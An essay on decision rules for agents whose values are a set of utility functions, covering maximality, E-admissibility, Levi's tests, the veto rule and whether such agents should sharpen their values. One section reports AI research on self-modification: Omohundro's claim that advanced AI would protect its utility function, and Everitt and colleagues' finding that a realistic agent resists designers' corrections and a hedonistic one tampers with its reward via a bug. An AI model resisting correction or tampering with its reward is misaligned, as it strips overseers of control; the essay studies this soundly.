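# Decision rules for agents with imprecise values, and whether such agents may sharpen their own values

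## Values represented by a set of utility functions

Standard decision theory represents an agent's values with one utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Some agents' values are too imprecise for this. For example, a person may prefer neither of two careers without thinking them exactly equal, and no single utility function can represent that attitude. Economists and philosophers often model such a person with a set of utility functions instead. If an agent with such a set can accept a change that narrows it, making its values more precise, should it? This question matters to people who have to settle what they care about, and to AI safety researchers, who disagree over whether a capable artificial agent would keep imprecise values or get rid of them.

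### Expected utility and complete preferences

An agent rarely knows exactly which outcome its choice will bring. Decision theorists therefore treat an option as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. To get the expected utility of a lottery L, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(L) = p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + …

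Under the standard theory, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, a rational agent takes the action with the greatest expected (probability-weighted) utility. For example, a coin flip between an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has expected utility 5. Only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter, so doubling every utility or adding 100 to each changes no choices. A utility of 10 therefore means nothing in isolation, and comparing a 10 under one utility function with a 10 under another requires a further convention.

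The case for describing an agent this way rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Thornley (2023) states it in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of any lottery, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Completeness requires that for all lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y or Y at least as much as X.

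Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, an agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. This is a substantive assumption, and imprecise values violate it, although it can look like a truism because an agent facing two options has to do something.

### The small-improvement argument

*Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better to this person. If the legal career paid one dollar more over a lifetime, the person would prefer it to the original legal career but would still not prefer it to the musical one.

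If the person had been indifferent between the two original careers, law with the dollar would have to beat music, because it beats law alone. Law with the dollar does not beat music, so the person was not indifferent. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Hsieh trace a version about preferences to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

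An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it lacks a preference between them and a small improvement to either would not create one. An agent is indifferent when it lacks a preference but any small improvement would create one. In Thornley's example, adding a bill to either of two pots of ten dollar bills settles the choice between them, but adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not settle the choice between the egg and a long-lost wedding album. Gustafsson (2022) generalizes this test in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A sweetening of an option is just like the original except that it is certainly superior in some respect the agent cares about, and a souring is certainly inferior in some such respect. Every sweetening or souring breaks indifference, but a preferential gap survives at least one.

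Bales and colleagues describe an agent who has time to save only one parent. Free grief counselling is available if one of them in particular dies, but this doesn't settle the agent's choice. They also give a low-stakes example, in which someone torn between bowling and a picnic stays torn after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. In ordinary speech we would probably call this second person indifferent, so Bales and colleagues mostly avoid the word.

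Choices between only two options may not show whether an agent is indifferent or has a preferential gap. An indifferent agent might sometimes take the egg and sometimes the album, but Thornley argues that an agent with a gap can also choose arbitrarily, so this behaviour doesn't establish indifference. An observer needs a third option, the egg plus a dollar, to distinguish the two attitudes.

Some philosophers reject this argument because they think the two careers do have a definite order that we don't know. Others reject it because they think the logic of comparative words leaves no room for options that are neither better, nor worse, nor equal. Both objections apply more to claims about what is valuable than to claims about what an agent prefers, since someone might be wrong to think the careers unranked and still have no preference between them. To show that a rational agent could be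 in that state, Bales and colleagues give a second argument that does not rely on intuitions about careers or parents. Agents can perform only finitely many computations, but their actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, so a theory that requires a coherent ranking of all outcomes requires the impossible. This argument supports unranked options of a less interesting kind, which the agent has never compared.

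### Preference as unanimity

A single utility function cannot represent a gap in an agent's preferences, because it gives each outcome a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that any two alternatives are comparable. As Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another, Aumann's utility function gives the preferred one more expected utility, but the agent need not prefer a lottery that has more expected utility. Maximizing such a function therefore yields an option to which the agent prefers nothing else on the menu, but the function does not show where the gaps lie.

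Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, recovered the missing information by using many functions at once. They proved that preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms other than Completeness have a set U of utility functions behind them, such that

the agent likes x at least as much as y if and only if EU(x) ≥ EU(y) under every u in U.

Evren compares an agent of this kind to a coalition that follows the Pareto rule, ranking one option above another only if no member objects. When the functions in U conflict over two options, the agent has no preference between them.

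Let U be the agent's value set. An option x is unanimously better than y when x has strictly higher expected utility under every function in U. In the running example, A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with a small bonus, A- is the same career with a small loss, and B is the musical career. The value set contains two functions, u1 and u2.

| | A+ | A | A- | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
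| u2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and A above A-, so A+ is unanimously better than A, and A is unanimously better than A-. B has a gap with each of the three, because every version of law beats B by at least 9 under u1 and loses to B by at least 8 under u2. Improving A to A+ does not close the gap, and neither would raising B by one point under both functions. But if each further bonus added one point under both functions, more than nine bonuses on top of A would lift it above B even under u2, and the agent would then prefer law.

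More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues prove that the representing set is unique only "in a well-defined sense". In the example, let m be the average of u1 and u2, which gives A+ 6.5, A 5.5, B 5 and A- 4.5. Whenever u1 and u2 both give x a higher value than y, m does too, so adding m to the value set changes none of the agent's preferences. The same holds for any other weighted average, so a set of two functions represents the same preferences as the set of all their mixtures.

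Dubra and colleagues require only that no function rank x below y, so x can be strictly preferred to y even if one function rates them equal. Consider a lottery that gives A+ with probability 10/11 and B otherwise. Under u1 it is worth exactly 10, the same as A. Under u2 it is worth about 2.7, while A is worth 1. Dubra and colleagues would therefore count the lottery as preferred to A, but it fails a strict test, which requires every function to rank it above A. Evren's theorem identifies the preferences for which a strict test works, meaning that every function in the set respects every strict preference. The two tests agree on the four outcomes in the table because none of them are tied.

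### A cost of the model

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a case that makes the unanimity representation look odd. Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both. She has a preferential gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She is then offered a fair coin flip that would decide which of the two trades she gets. The question is whether she should prefer the flip to keeping what she has.

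Mira's values can be represented by a set of two utility functions. One counts a marble as 3 and a matchstick as 1, and the other counts a marble as 1 and a matchstick as 3. Each trade is worth -2 under one function and 10 under the other, which produces her two gaps. The coin flip is worth 4 under both, so Mira must prefer it to keeping what she has, although she doesn't prefer either of its prizes to keeping what she has.

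Lederman's first reaction is that such a preference would be baseless in someone who does not care about coin flips as such. But he shows that if Mira treats gambles in marbles alone, or in matchsticks alone, as worth their average, the Independence axiom commits her to preferring the flip. An agent with a value set satisfies Independence because each function in the set does. So a person who cannot accept Mira's preference has a reason to doubt the whole model, whatever decision rule is used with it. Most writers on value sets accept the preference, and it seems to me less strange than giving up Independence.

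### What the set stands for

Philosophers have offered at least three readings of why an agent's values might need a set of utility functions. On one, the values are incommensurable. They "lack a common measure", as Chang (2013) puts it in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, and a career in music is neither better than one in law, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang herself holds that some such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. On another reading, the values are vague. One of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Each function in the set is one admissible way of drawing the line. John Broome is the best-known defender of this view, though his main argument for it depends on a principle that several philosophers have attacked with counterexamples.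 The remaining reading treats the set as an unresolved conflict. Isaac Levi argued in his 1986 book *Hard Choices* that agents often have to choose without having balanced their competing values, and Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, traces gaps in preferences to people who regard several utility functions as reasonable bases for a decision. Narrowing the set means something different on each reading. If the values are incommensurable, the agent would come to rank things that have no ranking. If they are vague, it would be stipulating a boundary. If the conflict is merely unresolved, narrowing the set might be the proper result of further thought, as long as the agent doesn't do it merely for convenience.

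Throughout, the agent has one probability function, which every function in the value set uses, so any imprecision is in the agent's values. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in tastes, where an agent has one probability function and several utility functions, from indecisiveness in beliefs, where it has several probability functions. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau) treats the general case, with both at once.

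### Changing the set

A sharpening replaces the value set with a non-empty proper subset of itself. A complete sharpening leaves exactly one function. The only non-empty proper subsets of {u1, u2} are {u1} and {u2}, so both of its sharpenings are complete. An agent that sharpens to {u1} ranks the options, from best to worst, A+, A, A-, B. An agent that sharpens to {u2} ranks them B, A+, A, A-.

With a third function in the set, a sharpening can close some preference gaps and leave others open. If an agent starts with {u1, m, u2} and drops u2, both remaining functions rank A+ and A above B, so those two gaps close. The gap between A- and B remains because u1 ranks A- higher by 9 points and m ranks B higher by half a point. Dropping only m also counts as a sharpening, but it doesn't change the agent's preferences.

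Sharpening never reverses a preference, because if every function in U ranks x strictly above y, so does every function in any subset of U. Sharpening can only preserve the agent's rankings or add to them. It moves the agent toward less incompleteness, the opposite direction from the "more incomplete than" relation that Karni and Vierø define between preference relations.

A replacement is a change that brings in a utility function from outside the value set, and it carries no such guarantee. Let u3 give A- 6, A 5, A+ 4 and B 0. An agent that swaps {u1, u2} for {u3} would give up A for A-, losing one point under both of its original functions. Even adding u3 while keeping u1 and u2 removes a preference, because A+ is then no longer unanimously better than A. Some replacements, such as swapping {u1, u2} for {m}, keep all of the agent's old preferences. That swap is a replacement because the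 value set in the example is {u1, u2}, but it would be a sharpening if the set had contained all the mixtures of u1 and u2 from the start. Whether a change is a sharpening or a replacement thus depends on which set one takes the agent to have.

An agent should be wary of moving to u3 because the result is worse under both of its current functions. Moving to {u1} is harder to judge. The change preserves all the agent's existing preferences, and it might protect the agent from a money pump, a sequence of offers that leaves it with something worse, by its own values, than it could have had. But if the agent will next choose between A and B, sharpening to {u1} leads it to choose A, which is 10 points better than B under u1 and 9 points worse under u2. The alternative is keeping, which means declining the change and making later choices with both functions. Whether the agent may, must or must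 not accept a sharpening depends on the rule it uses to choose when its functions conflict, and the main candidate rules differ on this.

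## Rules for choosing with a set of utility functions

Optimality is the most direct way to extend expected utility maximization to a value set. It permits an option only if the agent likes it at least as much as every other option. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, objects that optimality permits nothing when the agent cannot compare two options. Someone choosing between A, the legal career, and B, the musical career, would have no permissible choice, yet Bradley thinks such a person may normally take either. Each of the main alternatives to optimality gives this person at least one permissible choice, though the alternatives do not always permit the same one.

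Much of the work on these alternatives concerns agents who have one utility function and several probability functions, but the definitions and most of the proofs also apply to value sets. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain is between 30% and 60%. A bet on rain then has a range of expected utilities, each a weighted average of the bet's utility if it rains and its utility if it doesn't. Similarly, if an agent's value set contains u1, u2 and their mixtures, a career has a range of utilities, each a weighted average of its utility under u1 and its utility under u2. The weight on u1 corresponds to the probability of rain.

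### Maximality

Maximality permits an option if no available option is unanimously better. Formally, it permits x from a menu M if and only if

there is no y in M such that EU(y) > EU(x) under every u in U.

Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) traces the word "maximal" to Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice. Peter Walley adopted the rule for sets of probability functions in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Maximality permits both A and B, because each is better than the other under one function, but it forbids A- whenever A is available.

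A stricter version also excludes an option if another is at least as good under every function and better under at least one. The lottery that gives A+ with probability 10/11 and B otherwise ties with A under u1 and beats it under u2, so only the permissive version allows an agent to choose A when the lottery is available. Walley's definition includes an extra condition of this kind. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gets the same effect, under a mild technical assumption, by removing such options before applying the permissive test. The two versions differ only where options tie under some function.

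Bradley proposes an even stricter rule, which also excludes any option the agent regards as equal to an excluded one. This rule differs from the stricter version of maximality only if the agent's preferences are intransitive, and preferences that come from a value set are always transitive.

### E-admissibility

E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") permits an option only if it is best in the whole menu for some function in the value set. Formally, it permits x from M if and only if

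there is some u in U such that EU(x) ≥ EU(y) for every y in M.

Isaac Levi proposed the rule in 1974 for sets of probability functions and developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and *Hard Choices* (1986). In the chapter "Choice and Foreknowledge" of *Hard Choices*, he applies it to conflicts of value. On his view, an agent's commitments leave open certain ways of evaluating the options, and a rational agent should choose an option that ranks best on at least one of those evaluations.

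Every E-admissible option is maximal. If x is best in M under some function u in the value set, then no option in M has higher expected utility than x under u. So no option is unanimously better than x, since that would require higher expected utility under every function. This proof needs the permissive version of maximality, because the stricter version can forbid an E-admissible option. When the agent can choose between A and the lottery, A is E-admissible because it ties for best under u1, but the stricter version forbids it.

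The converse holds for menus of two options, as Troffaes notes. If y is not unanimously better than x, then x does at least as well as y under some function, and since y is its only rival, x is E-admissible. In a larger menu, x may need a different function for each rival. Maximality allows this, but E-admissibility requires one function under which x does at least as well as every rival.

To see the difference, suppose the person choosing between law and music could also become a contracts lawyer for an orchestra. This compromise, C, is worth 4 under both functions. A better-paid post with the same orchestra, D, is worth 6 under both.

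| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| u2 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

When the options are A, B and C, maximality permits C because neither A nor B is better than C under both utility functions. A is worse than C under u2, and B is worse than C under u1. E-admissibility forbids C because it is not best under either function.

Adding mixtures to the value set does not make C the best option under any of them. With weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, A is worth 1 + 9w and B is worth 10 − 10w. These are equal at w = 9/19, where both are worth about 5.26, and at any other weight one of the two is worth more. C is worth 4 under every mixture.

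Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with the same structure in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. One bet pays 1 if a certain state of the world obtains, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third option pays 0.4 regardless. The agent considers any probability of the state from 0.25 to 0.75 permissible. All three options are maximal, but the third is not E-admissible, because at every permissible probability one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5.

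### Whether the set must contain mixtures

Suppose the orchestra offers D instead of C. D is not best under u1 or u2, so if the value set contains only those two functions, E-admissibility forbids D as well. But D is best under some mixtures of the two. With weight w on u1, D is at least as good as A when 1 + 9w ≤ 6 and at least as good as B when 10 − 10w ≤ 6, so D is best for every w between 0.4 and 5/9. The equal mixture, for example, gives A 5.5, B 5 and D 6.

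A value set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The set {u1, u2} is not convex, but it represents the same preferences as the convex set of all mixtures of u1 and u2. Maximality depends only on those preferences, so it permits D with either set. E-admissibility permits D only with the convex set, so it matters whether a rational agent's value set must be convex.

Levi thinks it does. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi, 2006), he imagines Tony and George, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq war. Tony ranks immediate withdrawal first, George ranks staying first, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. Levi scales each man's utilities so that his best option is worth 1 and his worst is worth 0. If the phased withdrawal is worth less than 0.5 to both, it is closer to the worst option than to the best, and no average of their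 views puts it first. Levi calls such an option second worst. He finds it attractive to forbid second-worst compromises and permit others, and he argues that convexity delivers this result. On his scale, C is worth 0.4 and 0.33, and D is worth 0.6 and 0.56.

Levi's dividing line needs a small correction. A compromise worth 0.9 to one man and 0.05 to the other is not second worst by his definition, but no average of their views puts it first. Some average puts a compromise first exactly when its two scaled values add up to at least 1. C fails this condition and D meets it, so the correction doesn't affect the example.

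Levi's other argument appeals to open-mindedness. An average of two utility functions keeps every preference they share, so he thinks an agent who is suspending judgment between the two has no grounds for excluding it. He concludes that a minimal standard of rationality should keep all the averages in the agent's set.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that the reasoning about shared preferences fails when two people disagree about both probabilities and utilities, because no compromise strictly between their positions then preserves every preference they share. Levi replies that the agent should pair each permissible probability function with each permissible utility function, which in the two-person case gives four ways of calculating expected utility. The sets of probability functions and utility functions can then each be convex, although the resulting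 set of expected utility functions need not be. Levi assumes here that an agent's probabilities and values can vary independently, and he says that his three critics reject this assumption. They accept E-admissibility but hold that a compromise like D is permissible in some cases and not in others.

The 1989 result does not apply to an agent with only one probability function, because averaging that agent's utility functions preserves every preference they share. Schervish and colleagues treat convexity as uncontroversial in the reverse case, where an agent has one utility function and several probability functions. The remaining question is whether an agent who takes u1 and u2 seriously must also take seriously every weighted average of them.

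Whether the set should be convex probably depends on how the agent came to have it. *Value Structures*, another chapter of *Hard Choices* (1986), describes Jones, who is committed to repaying a debt. His commitment ranks paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying, but leaves open how the two methods compare. If an agent's value set consists of all the utility functions that its commitments leave open, and each commitment ranks one option above another, then the set is convex, because an average of functions that satisfy such a commitment also satisfies it. But someone might instead be torn between two specific outlooks, such as the moral teachings of two traditions. If they have considered a blend of the two and rejected it, Levi's appeal to open-mindedness has less force.

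### Comparing options in pairs or over the whole menu

An agent can apply maximality by comparing options two at a time, but not E-admissibility. In the example, E-admissibility permits C when either A or B is the only alternative, but forbids C when both are available. This violates a condition many choice theorists accept, that an option permissible in each of several menus should be permissible in the menu that combines them. Maximality satisfies the condition. Levi accepts that his rule does not, and sees nothing irrational in this. In his view, choosing C over A doesn't commit the agent to thinking that C is better, and shows only that at least one permissible function ranks C at least as high as A.

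Comparing options in pairs also has the advantage of requiring only the agent's preferences. Under E-admissibility, two agents with exactly the same preferences may have different permissible choices, for example if one has the value set {u1, u2} and the other has all mixtures of u1 and u2. Anyone who thinks utility functions merely summarize preferences will find this hard to accept. Schervish and colleagues, however, consider it informative that E-admissibility can distinguish between sets that agree on every pairwise comparison.

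Levi's main objection to maximality is that it discards information about how much better one option is than another. He describes two bets on two possible states. Each bet wins $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, the bets win in opposite states, and the agent may decline both. Utility is proportional to money, and every probability is permissible. The expected values of the two bets always add up to $10, so at least one bet is worth $5 or more, and declining is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 and loses $55, the expected values add up to -$10, and declining is best whenever the probability of each state is between 45% and 55%. Maximality permits declining in both cases, whereas E-admissibility permits it only in the second.

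Randomizing gives a further reason to doubt that C is permissible. A fair coin flip between A and B is worth 5 under u1 and 5.5 under u2, so it is unanimously better than C. So is any lottery between A and B that gives A a probability between 0.4 and 2/3. No such lottery is unanimously better than D, because A's probability would have to be above 0.6 for the lottery to be better under u1 and below 4/9 for it to be better under u2. Troffaes uses an example like C to suggest that maximality permits too much, and he proves that no lottery over the other options is unanimously better than an E-admissible option. This is because an option that is at least as good as each rival under some utility function u in the set is also at least as good as any lottery over those rivals under u.

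But if the coin flip is available, it belongs on the menu, and then maximality forbids C too. Walley proved more generally that the two rules permit exactly the same options when the menu includes every lottery over its options and the set of functions is convex and contains its boundary. The result can fail if the set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct a three-option menu and a convex set of this kind for which, even after they add every lottery, one of the maximal options is not best under any function in the set. This cannot happen when the set consists of all the mixtures of finitely many functions.

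The remaining disagreement is about menus without lotteries. Levi thinks such menus are the normal case, since if every lottery were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. But he still forbids options like C when the agent cannot randomize, because he thinks one should never choose an option that no permissible function ranks best. He compares this rule to never judging a proposition true after ruling it out as a possibility.

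A defender of maximality can answer that if the coin flip is unavailable, no option is better than C. The strength of this answer depends on what the value set represents. Levi considers someone who has one precise probability function but doesn't know which one it is, and who can still be sure that declining the $55 bets is not best. A similar argument applies to C if the agent's values are vague. Every way of making them precise ranks A or B above C, so it is hard to see why the agent should choose C. But if law and music are incommensurable, no function in the set is a candidate for the correct ranking. Maximality then looks more reasonable, because it matters less that no single function ranks C first.

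### Levi's further tests

When several options are E-admissible, Levi allows an agent to choose among them with a secondary test. This test doesn't resolve the underlying conflict, which he thinks should be settled by further inquiry. His main example is security, which selects the E-admissible option with the best worst case. The worst case can be the worst possible outcome or, as in his 1999 paper, the lowest expected utility that any permissible function assigns to the option. He doesn't require agents to use security. He also doesn't regard it as pessimism, because the agent has already used all its beliefs to find the E-admissible options.

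Levi's earlier statements of the rule also apply a test before security. Roughly, the test favours E-admissible options that keep the other E-admissible options open, for example by postponing the decision. It makes no difference if each option is final, as the careers are here.

The order of the tests matters. Other philosophers, including Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, apply the worst-case test to the whole menu. In the table, the worst cases of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 4, so Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule would select C. Levi's rule first excludes C, then selects A because its worst case is better than B's. If the menu contains only A and C, both are E-admissible and Levi's rule selects C. Adding B therefore changes the agent's choice from C to A, even though the agent does not choose B. Levi acknowledges that security can have this effect.

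| Menu | Maximality | E-admissibility with {u1, u2} | E-admissibility with all mixtures | Levi's rule with all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A, C | A, C | A, C | C |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B | A, B | A |
| A, B, D | A, B, D | A, B | A, B, D | D |

The last column, unlike the others, assumes that u1 and u2 share a scale, because the security test compares A's value under u2 with B's value under u1. The agent's preferences don't determine a shared scale. Adding 2 to every value under u1 leaves those preferences unchanged, but it raises B's worst case from 0 to 2, while A's stays at 1. Levi's rule would then select B from the menu of A, B and C. If we instead assign 1 to each function's best career on the menu and 0 to its worst, as Levi does for Tony and George, then A and B both have a worst case of 0 and the test doesn't favor either.

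The problem does not arise in Levi's 1999 paper, because he assumes that the agent has one precise utility function and several probability functions, so every expected utility is on the same scale. E-admissibility does not need a common scale even when there are several utility functions. Stretching u1 changes the weight we attach to each mixture, but the set of all mixtures still gives the same rankings of the options.

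### The veto rule

The veto rule gives special treatment to the agent's current state. If that state is s, the rule permits the agent to move to another option x only if

EU(x) > EU(s) under every u in U.

Any one function in the value set can block a move away from s. The economist Truman Bewley introduced such a rule, which he called the inertia assumption, in a 1986 paper on agents with several probability functions. Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) describes Bewley's approach as a model of people's tendency to stick to the status quo, and notes that economists have used it to explain reluctance to trade. Two people who each hold something the other might want may both keep what they have, because neither is sure that trading would be an improvement.

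When several options are unanimously better than the current state, the veto rule doesn't settle which to take. An agent can then apply maximality to those options and choose one that is not unanimously worse than any other. Any option chosen this way is also maximal in the whole menu, because anything unanimously better than it would also be unanimously better than the current state, and so would already be one of those options.

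The veto rule and E-admissibility can conflict. Suppose the person already works for the orchestra in C and receives offers of both A and B. Neither offer is better than C under every function, so the veto rule requires staying. E-admissibility forbids staying, because C is not best under any function or any mixture of them. An agent following both rules would have no permissible choice, unless it could also toss a coin between A and B, which every function ranks above C.

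A lawyer and a musician with the same values and the same two careers on offer will each keep their current career under the veto rule. This may be reasonable if changing careers has drawbacks, but those belong in the description of the options, and the rule favours the current career even when there are none. The agent must also know which option is the status quo, and a student who has taken up neither career has no obvious one, unless it is putting off the decision.

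In a model from *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion* (2009), the agent defers the choice by default. It commits to one prospect over another only if that prospect is at least as good under every probability function in a set of the agent's possible future beliefs. This resembles the veto rule, except that the agent protects the opportunity to choose later.

The rules also differ in what happens when the set of functions shrinks. Troffaes observes that under maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking the set never makes a new option permissible. An option that is best for some function in the smaller set is also best for that function in the larger one. Likewise, if no rival beats an option under every function in the smaller set, no rival beats it under every function in the larger one. The worst-case test and the veto rule lack this property. Levi's rule selects C over A with both functions,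 but selects A with u1 alone. Under the veto rule, a musician with the set {u1, u2} must turn down the legal career, but may take it with u1 alone.

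## What each rule says about accepting a sharpening

The rules for choosing between careers also apply when the options are changes to the agent's own values. An agent offered a sharpening has at least two options, accepting it or keeping its current values. To apply any of the rules, the agent needs to know how good each option is under each function in its value set.

### How to value a change of values

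If an agent cares only about outcomes, a change to its values matters only through what the agent will later choose. Suppose the agent will choose from a menu M tomorrow. It can value a change today by predicting which option its later self would choose, and then calculating the expected utility of that option with today's functions. For each u in the present value set,

value of the change under u = EU(what the later self would choose from M) under u.

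AI researchers have used this method for agents with a single utility function. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. The robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also value playing checkers, because it would then play less chess, and its present function gives no value to checkers.

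*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of Omohundro's claim and shows when it fails. At each step, an agent's action can include changing the utility function that will guide its later choices. A realistic agent predicts its later actions from the function it will have by then, but values them with its present function. A hedonistic agent values the future with whatever function it will have at the time. An ignorant agent values the future with its present function, and wrongly assumes that it will keep acting on that function even if it changes it.

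In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for winning. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that resets the agent's utility function to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent enters the command because the new function gives every future the highest possible utility. A realistic agent doesn't, because its later self would no longer try to win. An ignorant agent expects to play the same chess either way, so it is indifferent and might damage itself by accident.

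Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts is equally good by its original utility function. The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. It also resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, which Everitt and colleagues list as a drawback.

An agent that maximizes u will choose the option in M with the most expected utility under u. A later self with some other function v will choose from the same menu, so its choice can't have more expected utility under u. Under u, keeping is therefore at least as good as any replacement. An agent with one utility function cannot sharpen, because a set with one member has no non-empty proper subset. Every change to its utility function is a replacement, so no change is better under u than keeping u.

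An agent with several functions can value changes as a realistic agent does, evaluating each change once with every function in its present set. The hedonistic method would give absurd results, because replacing the whole set with a function that assigns 1,000 to every career would look better than any sharpening. The ignorant method would make every sharpening look the same as keeping the present set.

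### Why a known complete sharpening is never unanimously worse

As Troffaes observed, under maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking an agent's value set never makes a new option on a menu permissible. For example, if a person sharpens to u1 and then takes the legal career, that choice was already permissible under their original values.

The stricter version of maximality is an exception. Suppose the later menu contains A, the legal career, and the lottery over A+ and B that ties with A under u1 and beats it under u2. With both functions in the set, the stricter version forbids A. After the agent sharpens to u1, only the tie remains, so the rule permits A. Sharpening can therefore leave this agent 1.7 points worse off under u2 and no better off under u1. The agent would avoid this problem if it later used u2 to break ties under u1.

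Showing that every later choice is permissible isn't enough to show that accepting the change is permissible, because the agent might have expected to do better by keeping. A separate argument covers complete sharpenings. Let u be any function in the value set, and suppose the agent knows that accepting the change will leave it with u alone. Its later self will choose an option x from M such that

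EU(x) ≥ EU(y) under u, for every y in M.

If the agent keeps its imprecise values instead, it will end up with an option from M or a lottery over several, and neither can beat x under u. So a known complete sharpening is never unanimously worse than keeping.

The same inequality gives an agent with one function a reason to refuse a replacement. Under u, no later self does better than one that maximizes u, and an agent with several functions gets that later self by sharpening to u. This holds even if the agent doesn't know which menu it will face, because a later self that maximizes u does at least as well under u as any other on each possible menu, and therefore on average.

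E-admissibility therefore permits a sharpening to u whatever other changes are available, because no change leads to a better later choice under u. Maximality also permits it, because every E-admissible option is maximal. The stricter version of maximality can forbid it, as the lottery example shows.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The first is that only outcomes matter. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption, modification-independence, under which neither the agent's utilities nor its beliefs about how the environment will respond depend on the changes it has made to itself. A person who values having an open mind, or who dislikes having picked their values for convenience, doesn't satisfy this assumption.

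A further assumption is that nobody reacts to the agent's values. Suppose a law firm learns that a candidate has sharpened to u1 and therefore offers only a junior post, worth 4 under u1 and 0 under u2. The candidate will later choose this post over the musical career. An undecided candidate would get the original offer and could toss a coin between A and B, which is worth 5 under u1 and 5.5 under u2. Sharpening is then worse than keeping under both u1 and u2. Reactions can also make a change more attractive. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions that a system might give up its goals if it believes that refusing to do so would very probably work against them.

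The later self must also maximize without mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the result of Everitt and colleagues does not hold for agents with bounded rationality, who can be harmed by the option to self-modify. Similarly, a person who sharpens to u1 and then chooses badly by u1 might have done better under both functions by not sharpening.

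The argument applies less clearly to an agent that hopes to discover which of its functions is right. Under u1, an inquiry that might end in favor of u2 is worse than sharpening to u1 immediately, and the reverse holds under u2. So the discovery has no value of its own under either function. Everitt and colleagues note a similar difficulty for agents meant to learn their utility function over time. If the function changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Levi thinks agents should resolve conflicts of value by further inquiry, and someone who agrees with him can reasonably doubt that the agent's current functions capture everything that matters about the offer.

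### What the rules permit in the career example

Suppose the later menu contains only A and B, and an agent that keeps both functions will choose between them by tossing a fair coin. The coin toss fits Thornley's definition in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), on which an agent lacks a preference between two options if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. He contrasts this with views on which the agent sticks with the status quo, as it does under the veto rule.

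The three paths then have the following values.

| Path | Later choice | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | A or B, by a fair coin | 5 | 5.5 |
| Sharpening to u1 | A | 10 | 1 |
| Sharpening to u2 | B | 0 | 10 |

Suppose first that the agent can only keep its values or sharpen to u1. Sharpening is better under u1 and keeping is better under u2, so maximality and E-admissibility permit both. The worst-case test selects keeping, because its worst value is 5 and the worst value of sharpening is 1. The veto rule also requires keeping, because having both functions is the status quo and sharpening to u1 is not better under u2.

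If the agent can also sharpen to u2, maximality still permits keeping, since neither sharpening is better than keeping under both functions. But if the value set contains only u1 and u2, E-admissibility forbids keeping, because each sharpening is best under its own function and keeping is best under neither. Levi's rule then selects sharpening to u1, whose worst case is 1, over sharpening to u2, whose worst case is 0. Adding the offer of u2 therefore changes the rule's choice from keeping to sharpening to u1, although the agent does not take the new offer.

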